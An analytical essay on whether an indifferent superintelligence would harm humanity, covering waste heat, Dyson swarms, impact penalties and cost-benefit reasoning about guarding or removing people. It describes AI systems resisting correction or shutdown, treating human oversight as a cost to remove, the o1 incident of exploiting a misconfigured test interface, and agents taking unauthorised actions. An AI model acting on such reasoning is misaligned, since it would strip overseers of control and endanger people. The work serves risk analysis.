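*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how increasing an agent's capability affects what happens when it pursues a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, not how the agent reached them. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network will probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective would do everything in its power to reach the highest-scoring outcome, which might look nothing like the world we know. Under the paper's conditions,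 avoiding catastrophe requires either an impractically large amount of information about what people want or a limit on the agent's capability, and the right limit also makes the agent useful.

One of the theorem's conditions is that skilled pursuit of an arbitrary objective leaves people far worse off than an untrained machine would, which is close to what a sceptic denies. The theorem explains why competence could be more dangerous than incompetence, but evidence that real objectives would have such results must come from elsewhere.

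### Modest targets and an uncertain world

It is less obvious that an agent with a modest target would push anything to extremes. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an Alignment Forum post, considers an AI that makes widgets. Conventional methods produce 10 widgets, efficient ones 15, and taking over the world 10⁶⁰. If the target is 15, the AI seems to have no reason to do more than run an efficient factory.

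But suppose its score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. Its expected score is then

−(average of v − 15)² − (variance of v)

A factory that makes 14 widgets half the time and 16 the other half has the right average, but it loses a point for the variance. The AI can reduce the variance by adding spare capacity, then by controlling its suppliers, and then by removing people who might interfere. This is the earlier problem of the hundred paperclips in mathematical form. The number of widgets stays ordinary while the AI pushes the variance to an extreme low.

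Uncertainty makes an agent careful with things its own goal might depend on, but people also need things that the goal doesn't depend on at all. According to *AGI is likely to be cautious*, extreme values are likely only if the agent knows its environment perfectly, which no real agent does. This is reasonable for some variables. Courier software with uncertain data about the brakes would slow the van down, since a crash delays the parcels, but it still wouldn't give the driver time for lunch. In the widget factory, uncertainty is the reason the agent takes control.

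### Heat

Waste heat is a physical example that doesn't depend on the machines wanting anything of ours. Nearly all the energy a machine on Earth uses ends up as heat in its surroundings, whether the machine proves theorems or makes paperclips.

People use roughly 600 exajoules of energy a year, which is about 2×10¹³ watts. Sunlight reaches the Earth at 1,361 watts per square metre over a disc of 1.28×10¹⁴ square metres, and the planet reflects about 30% of it, so it absorbs about 1.2×10¹⁷ watts. That is about 6,000 times human energy use. Thirteen doublings would multiply our energy use by 8,192, taking it past what the Earth absorbs from the Sun.

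Far fewer would change the climate. The Earth sheds heat in proportion to roughly the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so we can estimate the warming by scaling up from today's average of about 15 °C:

| Doublings of energy use | Watts used | Heat per square metre of the Earth's surface | Rough warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2×10¹³ | 0.04 W | 0.01 °C |
| 6 | 1.3×10¹⁵ | 2.5 W | 0.8 °C |
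| 10 | 2×10¹⁶ | 40 W | 12 °C |
| 13 | 1.6×10¹⁷ | 320 W | 69 °C |

These estimates leave out feedbacks such as melting ice and extra water vapour, which would probably make the warming worse. After six doublings, the heat is close to the 3 watts or so per square metre that greenhouse gases and other human influences now add. After ten doublings, most of today's farming would fail.

If energy use grew by 2% a year, ten doublings would take about 350 years. Industrial expansion run by AI systems might be much faster, though nobody knows by how much. If energy use doubled every year, ten doublings would take a decade. In *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, AISafety.info, a website run by specialists and volunteers, expects much shorter doubling times than we are used to. The page replies to forecasters who doubt that an AI could kill everyone, since some people live in remote places and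 would pose no threat to it. Living somewhere remote is a good defence against a weapon, but it wouldn't protect people from a change in the temperature of the whole planet.

The calculation depends on where the energy comes from. Solar panels on the ground add little heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. Fusion, fission and power beamed down from space do add heat. A system that relied on ground-level sunlight would avoid most of the warming, but it would compete with farms for more and more land.

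The machines would also have some reason to limit the heat, since computers need cooling. But manufacturers rate ordinary commercial electronics for surroundings of up to about 70 °C, a temperature that would kill people and crops. AISafety.info mentions the opposite possibility, that a system would cool its environment almost to absolute zero because computing is more efficient there. In either case, the planet would stay near 15 °C only by luck.

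In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that if AI systems held effectively all power and had no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion that, for example, boiled the oceans. If misaligned AI systems take over, he puts the chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity at about 25%, and the chance that it kills everyone at about 15%. The figures are far below 100% mainly because he thinks the systems would probably have some motive to keep people alive. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the figures are best read as one informed person's guesses.

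Greenblatt also considers a case where several AI systems hold power and only some of them want to grow fast. Fast growth happens anyway unless the others coordinate with them or fight them. Even if most of the systems preferred to grow slowly, that would not be enough to keep the planet cool.

### When the goods don't compete

Side effects can be good. A beekeeper who cares only about honey still pollinates the neighbours' orchards. A machine that deflected asteroids to protect its factories would also protect everyone on the planet. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model excludes such cases because, in the model, more of one good always leaves less room for the others.

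But shared interests of this kind would have to cover everything people need to survive. People need breathable air, water, food and a tolerable temperature all at once, so a conflict over any one of these is enough to kill them. An indifferent system might protect three of the four for its own reasons and ruin the other.

Diminishing returns work in two directions, and on the human side they make the loss serious. If welfare were the total amount of goods, the robot in the budget example would do no harm, because four amounts of 25 add up to 100, and so do three of 33 and one of 1. Human needs are closer to logarithmic, or worse, since no amount of housing makes up for a lack of air.

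Diminishing returns for the robot can protect people, but only if the robot also loses something by taking things. Suppose its score is the sum of the logarithms of its three goods, minus a penalty for effort. One more unit, shared equally among the goods, adds 0.04 to the score when each stands at 25, but only 0.03 when each stands at 33. If the penalty for moving a unit out of clean air is 0.035, the robot stops when its goods reach 28.6 each, which leaves 14.3 for clean air. If the penalty is 0.04 or more, it takes nothing. If there is no penalty, it reduces clean air all the way to the floor.

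### Penalties for changing the world

A designer can deliberately penalize the robot for reducing what its goal leaves out. If the robot loses 0.04 points for each unit that clean air falls below 25, it leaves the air alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is stricter. It holds every omitted attribute exactly where it started, so the robot can improve its score only by making people better off.

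A designer who could list everything worth protecting could have put it all in the objective, so researchers have looked for penalties that work without such a list. These usually measure how far the agent moves the world from a baseline, often what would have happened if it had done nothing, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes.

One of the best known is attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues developed around 2020. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, which needn't be things that people want. Before each action, the agent works out how well it could achieve each auxiliary goal afterwards, and how well it could achieve it if it did nothing now. Its adjusted reward is

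R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / scale

Here R is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, a₀ is doing nothing, and Qᵢ is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal i from then on. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the scale keeps the units comparable. Suppose a cleaning robot can drive around a vase or straight through it, and one auxiliary goal is to carry the vase to a shelf. Driving through the vase cuts the Q for that goal from, say, 10 to 0, so the robot incurs a penalty even though its cleaning task doesn't include protecting vases. The penalty counts gains in Q as well as losses, so it also discourages an agent from gathering power.

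An agent penalized strongly enough for making large changes of any kind might leave people alone even if it gave their welfare no weight. So indifference could be safe in principle, but only if someone had built in the penalty and it measured the right thing.

That second condition is hard to meet. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that this method protects the agent's own options. Suppose a very capable agent floods a village that it could easily rebuild. It can still achieve almost anything it could before, so the penalty is small, even if the people drown and it never rebuilds the village. Greater power could make this worse, because a more powerful agent can undo more of what it does.

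According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), impact measures also work only in relatively simple settings such as grid worlds, partly because the agent has to observe the full state of its environment. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted the idea to language-model agents and kept the rate of bad outcomes close to a chosen target in tests, but they say their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

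Developers of language models have mostly relied on other methods. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, for example, describes written guidance for its models to fill in the details of a task while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". Researchers have mostly studied the problem by testing finished agents, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), which looks at training instead.

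Tests suggest that the problem remains unsolved. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 leading models attempted 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent took an action nobody had authorised, such as writing to the wrong record or contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and averaged 8.4% otherwise. Models with similar completion rates differed by a factor of 4.7 in how often they took unauthorised actions. On *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a set of coding tasks built to expose this failure, agents completed more than 95% of the tasks but only 37% without causing harm.

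These failures are only partly relevant to an indifferent superintelligence. An agent that emails the wrong person because the request was unclear has probably misunderstood, so it is inattentive rather than indifferent. But the tests do show that an agent's success at a task is a poor guide to what else it changed while doing it.

### Correcting the goal along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy is for a person to check the state of the world at regular intervals and then keep the objective, replace it or switch the robot off. In the example where clean air starts at 70, the person would tell the robot to increase the three scarce goods, then switch it off when all four goods reached 25.

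Frequently correcting the robot's objective works only if the robot is efficient, meaning that it never destroys more of an omitted good than its gains require. A wasteful robot could wipe out clean air for a trivial gain in housing before anyone checked, and the only guaranteed protection is to switch such a robot off at the start. With an efficient robot, frequent corrections improve welfare at each step. If the robot also holds constant whatever its current objective leaves out, the process converges on the best possible allocation.

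*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) proposes making the machine uncertain about what people want. Its only aim is to satisfy human preferences, which it has to learn from what people do and say. If it doesn't know whether anyone values the vase, it has a reason to go around it, and Russell expects such "minimally invasive" behaviour in general. Under the right assumptions, the machine also has no incentive to prevent people from switching it off, because their reaching for the switch is evidence that it is doing something they don't want. But this machine goes around the vase because somebody might want it, so it isn't indifferent.

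People can also keep correcting the robot's objective only if it changes the world slowly enough for them to react and lets them replace that objective. An industry that doubled every year would leave them little time. A far more powerful system with a fixed goal would also have a reason to refuse correction, just as the chess robot would resist being reprogrammed to prefer bridge.

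## If most resources lie in space, would Earth be left alone?

If a superintelligence did most of its building in space, people would escape many of the side effects of its growth, such as factories warming the oceans. Earth is also a very small part of the Solar System, so it might seem hardly worth taking.

### The case for benign neglect

Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose neural-network research underlies many speech-recognition systems, is a prominent defender of this view. In the BCG interview *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that most beings are mainly interested in others like themselves, because those are the ones they can work with or compete against. For example, politicians are interested in other politicians, and frogs in other frogs. He expects superintelligent AIs to be interested mostly in one another. He doesn't think they would kill us just because they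 were smarter, since we haven't killed off the ants, which together still weigh about as much as we do.

His other argument is that AIs would go where the resources are. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) reports a talk in which he said that the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light and that most resources lie outside our thin biosphere. He told the Guardian, in a remark quoted by Axios, that AIs would see "little point in getting stuck to our bit of the biosphere".

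The astronomer Martin Rees gives physical reasons for the same forecast. In Nautilus' *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic*, he calls Earth's biosphere "far from optimal" for advanced AI. He writes in Scientific American that electronic minds don't need liquid water or air and may prefer zero gravity, where very large structures are easier to build. A press report, *Deep space exploration could lead to emergence of new genetically modified humans*, quotes him as saying such minds would be "likely to leave our descendants undisturbed".

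Space also offers cold, which can reduce the energy needed for computing. The minimum energy a computer needs to erase one bit of information is proportional to the computer's temperature, so in principle a machine at 3 degrees above absolute zero needs only a hundredth as much as one at room temperature. Present chips use far more than this minimum, but better ones might come close to it. BBC's *If alien life is artificially intelligent, it may be stranger than we can imagine* (2023) suggests that silicon brains might move to colder regions away from planetary systems for this reason.

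Gravity also supports the argument. Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules, but lifting one out of Mercury's takes only 9. A builder who wants a lot of metal in space therefore has good reason to get it elsewhere.

These points suggest that a wider gap in power would mean less competition. A machine about as capable as we are would compete with us because it would need our power stations and factories. A far more capable one could operate where we can't live and run on resources we don't use, much as humans use uranium, which ants don't need.

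The argument that Earth would be left alone is weakest on sunlight, which is by far the largest supply of energy in the Solar System and which our crops depend on. Schmidhuber noted in his talk that nearly all of it escapes unused, then added, "It's not going to stay like that." The roboticist Hans Moravec expected something similar. A passage reproduced by Elon University describes his scenario of a company that goes bankrupt and leaves its robots unsupervised in space, where they compete and evolve until they have turned all the local material into machines and use all the available solar energy, which could include the light that now reaches Earth.

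### Why not take both?

Soares argues against expecting benign neglect, because an indifferent agent with enough time can take both the resources in space and those on Earth. However much energy the Sun has, the agent will also collect the biosphere's energy if doing so yields more energy than it takes.

The biosphere would be worth almost nothing as fuel to a system with a finished Dyson swarm. Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning all of them would release about 2×10²² joules, which the Sun gives off in about 50 millionths of a second. But the same energy would supply present human civilisation for about 30 years, so it would be worth far more to a system that was only starting to build a swarm.

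While machines are scarce, a growing AI system couldn't use every resource at once, so it would begin with whatever gave the best return. It would start on Earth, where people have already built mines, power stations and chip factories, and would probably use what was nearby before it could use anything else. The resources in space matter most later, and by then the early growth might already have ruined the planet.

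### Seventy-seven dollars

Suppose the system has left Earth without doing much damage and is collecting sunlight in space. How much would it lose by letting Earth keep the sunlight it receives?

Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of area πR², where R is its radius. By the time sunlight reaches us, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is our distance from the Sun. So the Earth's share is

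πR² / 4πd² = (R/d)² / 4

Earth has a radius of 6.4×10⁶ metres and is 1.5×10¹¹ metres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, a little under half a billionth. This agrees with Schmidhuber's figure.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compares the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth to $77 of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury-goods group LVMH. Arnault could lose $77 without noticing, but he won't send it to you just because of that. He might spend it on an expensive cookie if he wanted one. Whether he spends the money depends almost entirely on what he wants rather than on how rich he is. He also couldn't fund everything that costs $77, because he would run out of money after about two billion such things.

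Paul Christiano, responding to Soares, argues that most people and societies would give up more than a trillionth of their resources for all sorts of goals. A trillionth of what the world produces is about $100 a year, and we spend far more than that on protecting the environment or on honouring gods that most of us doubt exist. On this view, the comparison with Arnault is misleading because rich people do give up some of their wealth for many things they care about only slightly, and an AI might too.

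That is a good reason to ask whether an AI would care about us slightly, but it doesn't support the argument that Earth would be left alone because space is so large. Yudkowsky points out that an AI that wanted to keep us alive wouldn't need a large Solar System to do it. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion of them need 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that already reaches the Earth. Growing food takes much more than that, but the Earth alone gets plenty. An AI that cared about us could therefore support us without the rest of the Solar System, and having the rest would give an indifferent AI no reason to support us.

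### Would any system want all the sunlight?

Yudkowsky gives a commercial reason not to count on a superintelligence that needs only a few gigawatts and leaves nearly all the sunlight alone. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would regard it as a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or a start-up would carry on. Even if one superintelligence needed little power, a single more ambitious one could cover the Sun. The undemanding system might even build an ambitious one to do its work for it.

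To prevent anyone from building the others, a modest system would have to watch every laboratory on the planet indefinitely, which isn't a modest task.

Yudkowsky also argues that training on hard problems makes models persistent. His example is o1, a model that OpenAI tested on computer security in 2024. The program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 scanned the network, found a misconfigured interface that controlled the test machines, and launched a new copy of the program with a command that printed the answer. This shows that a model can be resourceful in finishing a task, but it isn't much evidence that the model wants more energy than its tasks require. o1 had a definite answer to find and no reason to continue afterwards, so this argument is weaker than the commercial one.

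### How a swarm would darken the Earth

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to know how easily a civilisation could spread between galaxies. Their paper *Eternity in six hours* (2013) works out how to build a Dyson swarm from the planet Mercury.

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A tenth of the available energy is used to launch rock and metal into space, and the rest is used to process the material or is lost. The material takes five years to become collectors orbiting the Sun, which beam energy back to Mercury to speed up the digging. They assume that the collectors are one-third efficient and that half of the planet is suitable for making them. Because more collectors mean faster digging, growth is exponential. The plan takes Mercury apart in 31 years, with most of the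 material removed in the last four.

Mercury orbits between us and the Sun, so collectors at that distance would block our light. If they were spread evenly and covered a tenth of the sphere around the Sun, the Earth would lose about a tenth of its sunlight. If their coverage doubled every year, the swarm would cover a thousandth of the sphere ten years before it was finished, and hardly anybody would notice. Five years before, it would cover 3%, and half of our sunlight would disappear in the final year.

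The 31-year schedule is probably too fast. thequantummilkman's *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* specifically criticises this part of the plan, and Armstrong and Sandberg themselves wonder how to cool Mercury's core. By a rough calculation, if most of the energy that didn't lift material turned into heat on the planet in those last four years, each square metre of Mercury would have to give off more than ten times as much heat as a square metre of the Sun's surface.

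A builder could avoid much of this by using less metal. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures allow for iron half a millimetre thick, but they expect the mirrors to be mostly film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Surrounding the Sun with this film would take about a thousandth of Mercury's mass, plus supports. So their plan is better evidence that a swarm is physically possible than of how long building one would take.

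Whether the Earth would freeze, as Soares expects, depends on what happens to the energy the swarm collects. If the swarm gave off its waste heat evenly in all directions, about as much energy as before would reach the Earth, but as infrared, which crops can't use to grow. The planet could stay fairly warm while everything that depended on photosynthesis died. If the swarm sent much of the energy elsewhere, for instance by launching spacecraft, the Earth would also get colder.

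### Leaving a gap

Yudkowsky's figure of 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ counts only the light that would hit the Earth. A simple hole in the swarm would let out more light than that, because sunlight reaches us from every part of the Sun's disc, which is about 1.4 million kilometres wide. A hole at Mercury's distance from the Sun would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across to let all of that light through, and most of the light that passed through it would miss the Earth.

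The hole would also have to move. The Earth takes a year to go around the Sun, while a collector at Mercury's distance takes 88 days, so different collectors would keep passing between the Earth and the Sun. Each could turn edge-on as it went by. Leaving a permanent clear belt around the Sun in the plane of the Earth's orbit would be simpler, but it would waste much more light.

| What the swarm leaves open | Share of sunlight lost | Same share of $170 billion |
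|---|---|---|
| Only the light that would reach the Earth | 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| A hole that follows the Earth | 1.4×10⁻⁵ | $2.3 million |
| A clear belt around the Sun | 0.7% | $1.3 billion |

A second layer of collectors farther out could catch most of the stray light and bring the cost back down towards $77. But that would take planning, and somebody would have to keep the gap clear of failed, drifting collectors for as long as the swarm lasted. An indifferent system has no reason to do this work, so the Earth wouldn't keep its sunlight just because its share is so small.

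### What it would cost to spare people

For a far more powerful AI, the main drawback of keeping Earth livable would probably be delay rather than lost sunlight. If the AI expanded as fast as it could, its waste heat might ruin the planet long before it finished building a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. To prevent that, it would have to grow more slowly at first or move industry into space sooner, and either choice would mean reaching other stars a little later.

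Christiano guesses killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He thinks keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, estimates that the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year, and that the AI would give up well below a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually reach.

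These shares look implausibly small until we work out what a delay costs. The universe is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up, so galaxies are constantly moving beyond the distance that anything leaving the Earth could ever travel. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates how quickly this happens. According to Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, the region we can still affect has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. Measured in a way that ignores the expansion itself, the radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about

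3 × 1 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1 in 5.5 billion

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. The share hardly changes for spacecraft travelling at 2% of the speed of light or faster, although slower ones can reach far fewer galaxies in total.

On these figures, a month's delay loses one part in 60 billion of the resources and a year's delay loses one part in 5 billion, so Greenblatt's estimate is consistent with Ord's. Christiano's range corresponds to delays of between two days and five years. Even the wasteful clear belt would fit within that range, because a system whose industry doubled every year would fall about four days behind if it had 0.7% less power.

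Ord calculates how much a delay would lose, but not how long the delay would be. Christiano and Greenblatt are both guessing at its length, since nobody knows how fast such an industry would grow or how much it would have to slow down to keep the Earth livable. Their conclusion doesn't depend much on the guess, though, because even a thousand-year delay would lose only one part in 5 million. Ord's figures assume the standard account of the universe's accelerating expansion, and he warns that the limits would need a new analysis if that account turned out to be wrong.

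How much an AI would give up also depends on what it spares. Greenblatt notes that preserving the Earth would take the most resources. The AI could use fewer by boiling the oceans and keeping people alive in a shelter. It could use fewer still by scanning their brains and running them as software, which might take a trillionth of its resources or less. An AI that wanted people to survive but had no interest in the Earth might well choose one of these options, so our survival wouldn't necessarily mean that it had left us alone.

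### When a month is expensive

A month's delay matters little only to an agent that cares about the very distant future and has no serious rivals. Suppose an AI values everything 5% less for each year it has to wait. By waiting a month, it would lose about 0.4% of what it hopes to gain, which is about 250 million times the loss on Ord's figures. Greenblatt acknowledges this exception but points out that an impatient AI would also have less to gain from a slow takeover and might be more willing to make a deal with people.

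Competition can have the same effect. If two AI systems each double their industry every year and one pauses for a month to protect the Earth, it ends up about 6% behind the other. That gap could decide a war, even though the galaxies lost during that month wouldn't matter to anyone. Greenblatt thinks the AIs might avoid this by coordinating. They would have a good reason to, because they would lose very little from a delay they all accepted. But if they couldn't trust one another, each would have an incentive to hurry.

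### The decision rule

Suppose sparing people lowers G, the agent's success at its own goals, by C and raises H, their welfare, by S. An agent that gives people a weight of w then spares them if

w × S > C

Let G be 1 if the agent gets everything it could from the reachable universe, and let S be 1 if humanity survives. The agent would then accept a delay of up to five years to save us if w is one in a billion, and up to 5,000 years if w is one in a million. If w is zero, it would not accept any delay.

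An indifferent agent therefore cares only whether C is positive or negative, while an agent with slight concern for us also cares how large C is. This is why Christiano and Yudkowsky can agree that an AI would give up very little by sparing us and still draw different conclusions. Christiano concludes that almost any motive to keep people alive would be enough. Yudkowsky replies that an agent with no such motive won't give up even that much. The rule also applies to slight ill will, because an agent with a small negative w could go to some trouble to harm us.

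How well an AI's concern for people protects us depends heavily on how it measures that concern. One reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. Killing all eight billion of us would lose it 8 billion points, so it would rather give up the Sun. The reader concluded that it would also slow its expansion to save us. But by Ord's lowest count there are 10²¹ stars within reach, worth 10²⁴ points to this AI. A month's delay would lose it about 2,000 times as many points as killing us, so it would wait only about 20 minutes. Giving each person a fixed value therefore protects us less as the rest of the universe becomes easier to reach. Setting aside a fixed share of everything for people avoids this problem.

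The same rule applies to a proposal by the economics writer Noah Smith, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025). He wants to speed up the development of space, which is much less hostile to machines than to people, so that the two compete less over scarce resources. He also observes that people in rich societies now buy more services and burden the Earth less. If mines and power stations in space were ready before a superintelligence arrived, it would gain less by using up the Earth in its first years. That would lower C, which could save us if the system cared a little about people. If the system were indifferent, lowering C would help only if C fell to zero or below, so that using the Earth's resources was no longer worth the effort. The trend in human spending doesn't show that this would happen, because people get tired of buying more things, while a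 machine with an open-ended goal might keep using more resources.

Besides lost sunlight and delay, C includes any damage that people might do to the system if it let them live. C is lower if people are useful to the system.

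## Would people be removed as a threat?

Suppose a woman converting her attic finds a wasps' nest under the roof. She has nothing against wasps and would ignore a nest at the far end of the garden, but these can sting her while she works. She could put up with the stings, wear a thick suit or destroy the nest. An indifferent AI might likewise act against people only because they could interrupt what it was doing.

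### What people could do to it

People could interrupt an AI by switching it off or retraining it to pursue a different goal. Stuart Russell sums up the chess robot's problem as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, builds on this in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. An AI can't be sure of staying switched on while people who might want to shut it off are still around, so Karnofsky thinks that a powerful enough AI with an ambitious aim its developers didn't intend would threaten to defeat humanity. By defeat he means that AIs rather than people decide what happens in the world, which could involve killing people or just "containing" them.

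Karnofsky says that people don't try to control the world because they couldn't, and because at least some of them would feel it was wrong. Neither reason would apply to an indifferent AI strong enough to win. He accepts that an AI with a modest enough aim wouldn't need such control. But he doubts that modest aims would last, since an AI that already had what it wanted would stop performing well, and its developers would replace it. He finds this part of his case less convincing than the rest.

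People could also build a rival superintelligence, as Soares warns, so they could be a threat even if they were weak themselves. That danger would fade with time. If people needed a year to build a second superintelligence and the first doubled its industry every month, the first's industry would have grown about 4,000-fold by the time the second started up. A rival is therefore most dangerous to a system that has barely begun to grow or that grows slowly.

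### Human override as a cost

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, treats people's power to overrule an AI as a cost that almost any goal has to bear. If an agent would achieve X with nobody interfering, it can expect to achieve

X − v × L

where v is the chance that people intervene and L is how much the agent loses on average when they do. Suppose a machine would calculate a quadrillion digits of pi if left alone, but there is a 10% chance that people will stop it halfway. On average it loses 5% of its digits. The same sum applies to a machine that makes paperclips, so either machine would gain from a lower v.

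Clark considers four responses: the agent can comply with people, become indispensable to them, influence them or remove them. His argument doesn't establish which it would choose, because that depends on the disadvantages of each. Removing people also means losing whatever they supply, a serious loss if the AI ran on a power grid they maintained. If people are already unlikely to intervene, the agent has so little to gain from the other three responses that it does best to comply.

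An agent has less reason to remove people if it expects them to catch its mistakes. A machine that suspected a bug in its own program would get more digits right if somebody checked them, even if it didn't care about that person's welfare. Clark's argument therefore covers only agents that expect no benefit from being corrected, and he acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common those would be. A wider gap in power probably makes such agents more likely, because people would catch fewer of a far more capable system's mistakes.

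Clark also concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction", which is similar to Gallow's objection to Bostrom's thesis. To predict what an AI would do, we need to know how large the incentive is and what the AI would lose by acting on it.

Much of Clark's paper is about AIs that do care about people's welfare. Such an AI wouldn't kill everyone, because that would defeat its goal, but it could still gain by weakening the few people who can overrule it. Suppose it adds up the welfare of eight billion people, a thousand of whom have that power. Even if those thousand lost everything, the total would fall by only about one part in eight million. Concern for welfare could therefore keep people alive without leaving them in charge, unless the AI counted the loss of control as a loss of welfare for everyone.

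### Guards instead of graves

In a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers whether an AI might guard people instead of killing them. He says that taking people apart sounds much easier than monitoring them closely enough to stop them from building a competing superintelligence while they try to evade the monitoring.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI risk since the 2000s, answered him in the discussion below the essay. He argued that an advanced AI society could assign several superintelligent police to each person. They would need little energy compared with what a human body uses, and even less compared with a trillionth of the society's resources. They could also help run the place where people lived. Shulman saw them as a few more copies of machines the society would already have everywhere else.

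His claim holds even if the guards are wasteful. Suppose each person has ten guards, and each guard uses a kilowatt, ten times as much as a human body. Guarding eight billion people then takes 8×10¹³ watts, which is about a fifth of a trillionth of the Sun's output but four times all the energy people use today. An AI with a Dyson swarm could easily spare that much power, but one that had only just taken over our power stations couldn't supply it. It could use fewer guards, but would run a greater risk.

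### Three costs

To see when an attack would be worthwhile, suppose that everything the AI hopes to achieve is worth a billion points to it and that it loses them all if people defeat it.

At a modest gap in power, the AI would probably win a fight with people, but it still shares a planet with them. If it does nothing about them, they have a 30% chance over the next ten years of shutting it down or building a rival that does, an expected loss of 300 million points. Guarding people uses resources worth 150 million points and leaves a 10% chance of defeat, for a total expected loss of 250 million. Attacking them loses the AI 80 million points in ruined industry and lost labour and also carries a 10% chance of defeat, for a total expected loss of 180 million.

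When the gap in power is vast, the AI has industry all over the Solar System. If it does nothing, people have a one in 10,000 chance of building something that defeats it. Guarding against them uses 1 point of resources and lowers that chance to two in a billion. Attacking them uses 2 points and leaves no risk.

| What the AI does about people | Cost at a modest gap | Cost at a vast gap |
|---|---|---|
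| Tolerates the risk | 300 million | 100,000 |
| Guards them | 250 million | 3 |
| Attacks them | 180 million | 2 |

These numbers are invented, and others would give a different result. If an attack at the modest gap had a 20% chance of ending in defeat, the AI would lose 280 million by attacking, which is more than it would lose by guarding. An AI too weak to win most fights could neither attack people nor guard them without large losses, so it would do best to put up with them.

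But whatever the numbers are, attacking can't save the AI more than guarding would use up, because the AI could always guard instead. As guarding takes fewer resources, the AI can gain less from attacking. In the table, attacking beats the next best option by 70 million points at the modest gap and by a single point at the vast one. The motive to attack is therefore strongest when the AI can win but can't yet contain people without using many resources.

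An agent that gives people no weight would still attack to gain that one point, so Soares can be right that killing people is easier even if Shulman is right that guarding them takes almost no resources. But almost any other consideration could outweigh one point. If living people were worth 2 points to the AI as objects of study, it would guard them. A little concern for people could also be enough. Under the previous section's decision rule, the AI would guard them if it gave their survival a weight above one in a billion at the vast gap, or above 0.07 at the modest gap.

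Paul Christiano's estimate favours guarding against people, rather than removing them, even more than the figures for the vast gap do. He thinks a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of people seriously inconveniencing it far below one in a billion, using far less than a trillionth of its resources. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, AIs with a strong enough advantage would need few resources to keep humanity alive and deal with any danger it might pose. But the essay makes this conditional on the AIs caring enough about people to save them from dying out when doing so takes trivially few resources.

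Karnofsky counts containment as a defeat for humanity, and people who hope that an indifferent AI would leave them alone presumably don't picture living under guard.

### If the gap is still growing

An AI that expects to become much stronger soon can also wait. If the 30% risk in the example is spread evenly over ten years, the AI loses about 35 million points by tolerating people for one more year, far fewer than it would lose by attacking. Waiting makes sense if the AI is confident that guarding against people will take few resources by the end of the year. So people might get through the most dangerous period without a fight if the gap in power widens quickly, but the AI has more reason to attack if the gap stays modest for a decade.

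In his notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt also argues that a takeover by less powerful AIs would probably kill a larger share of people, because such AIs would be less sure of winning otherwise. An AI that had gained only partial control might also kill people to keep it. But he thinks killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies for as long as it needed them.

Bystanders could become a threat because of what the AI does to their surroundings. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin disagrees with Greenblatt about how people would respond to explosive industrial growth. He thinks they would fight back and so would be unlikely to die passively as a by-product of that growth, unless they lost all their power almost at once. He therefore expects a takeover to cause either relatively few deaths or extinction.

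If Levin is right about the resistance, an AI that harms people as a side effect can end up with a reason to harm them on purpose. An AI whose factories began to ruin the climate would give eight billion people a reason to stop it. If the gap in power were modest, the threat of resistance might lead the AI to build more slowly, but it might also make an attack worthwhile when it wasn't before. If the gap were vast, resistance would make little difference to either decision.

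### When the AI has rivals

This section has so far considered only the threat that people pose to the AI. Christiano thinks that if humanity dies after an AI takeover, the most likely reason is conflict between powerful AI systems, because each might have to grow fast or seize people's resources to win.

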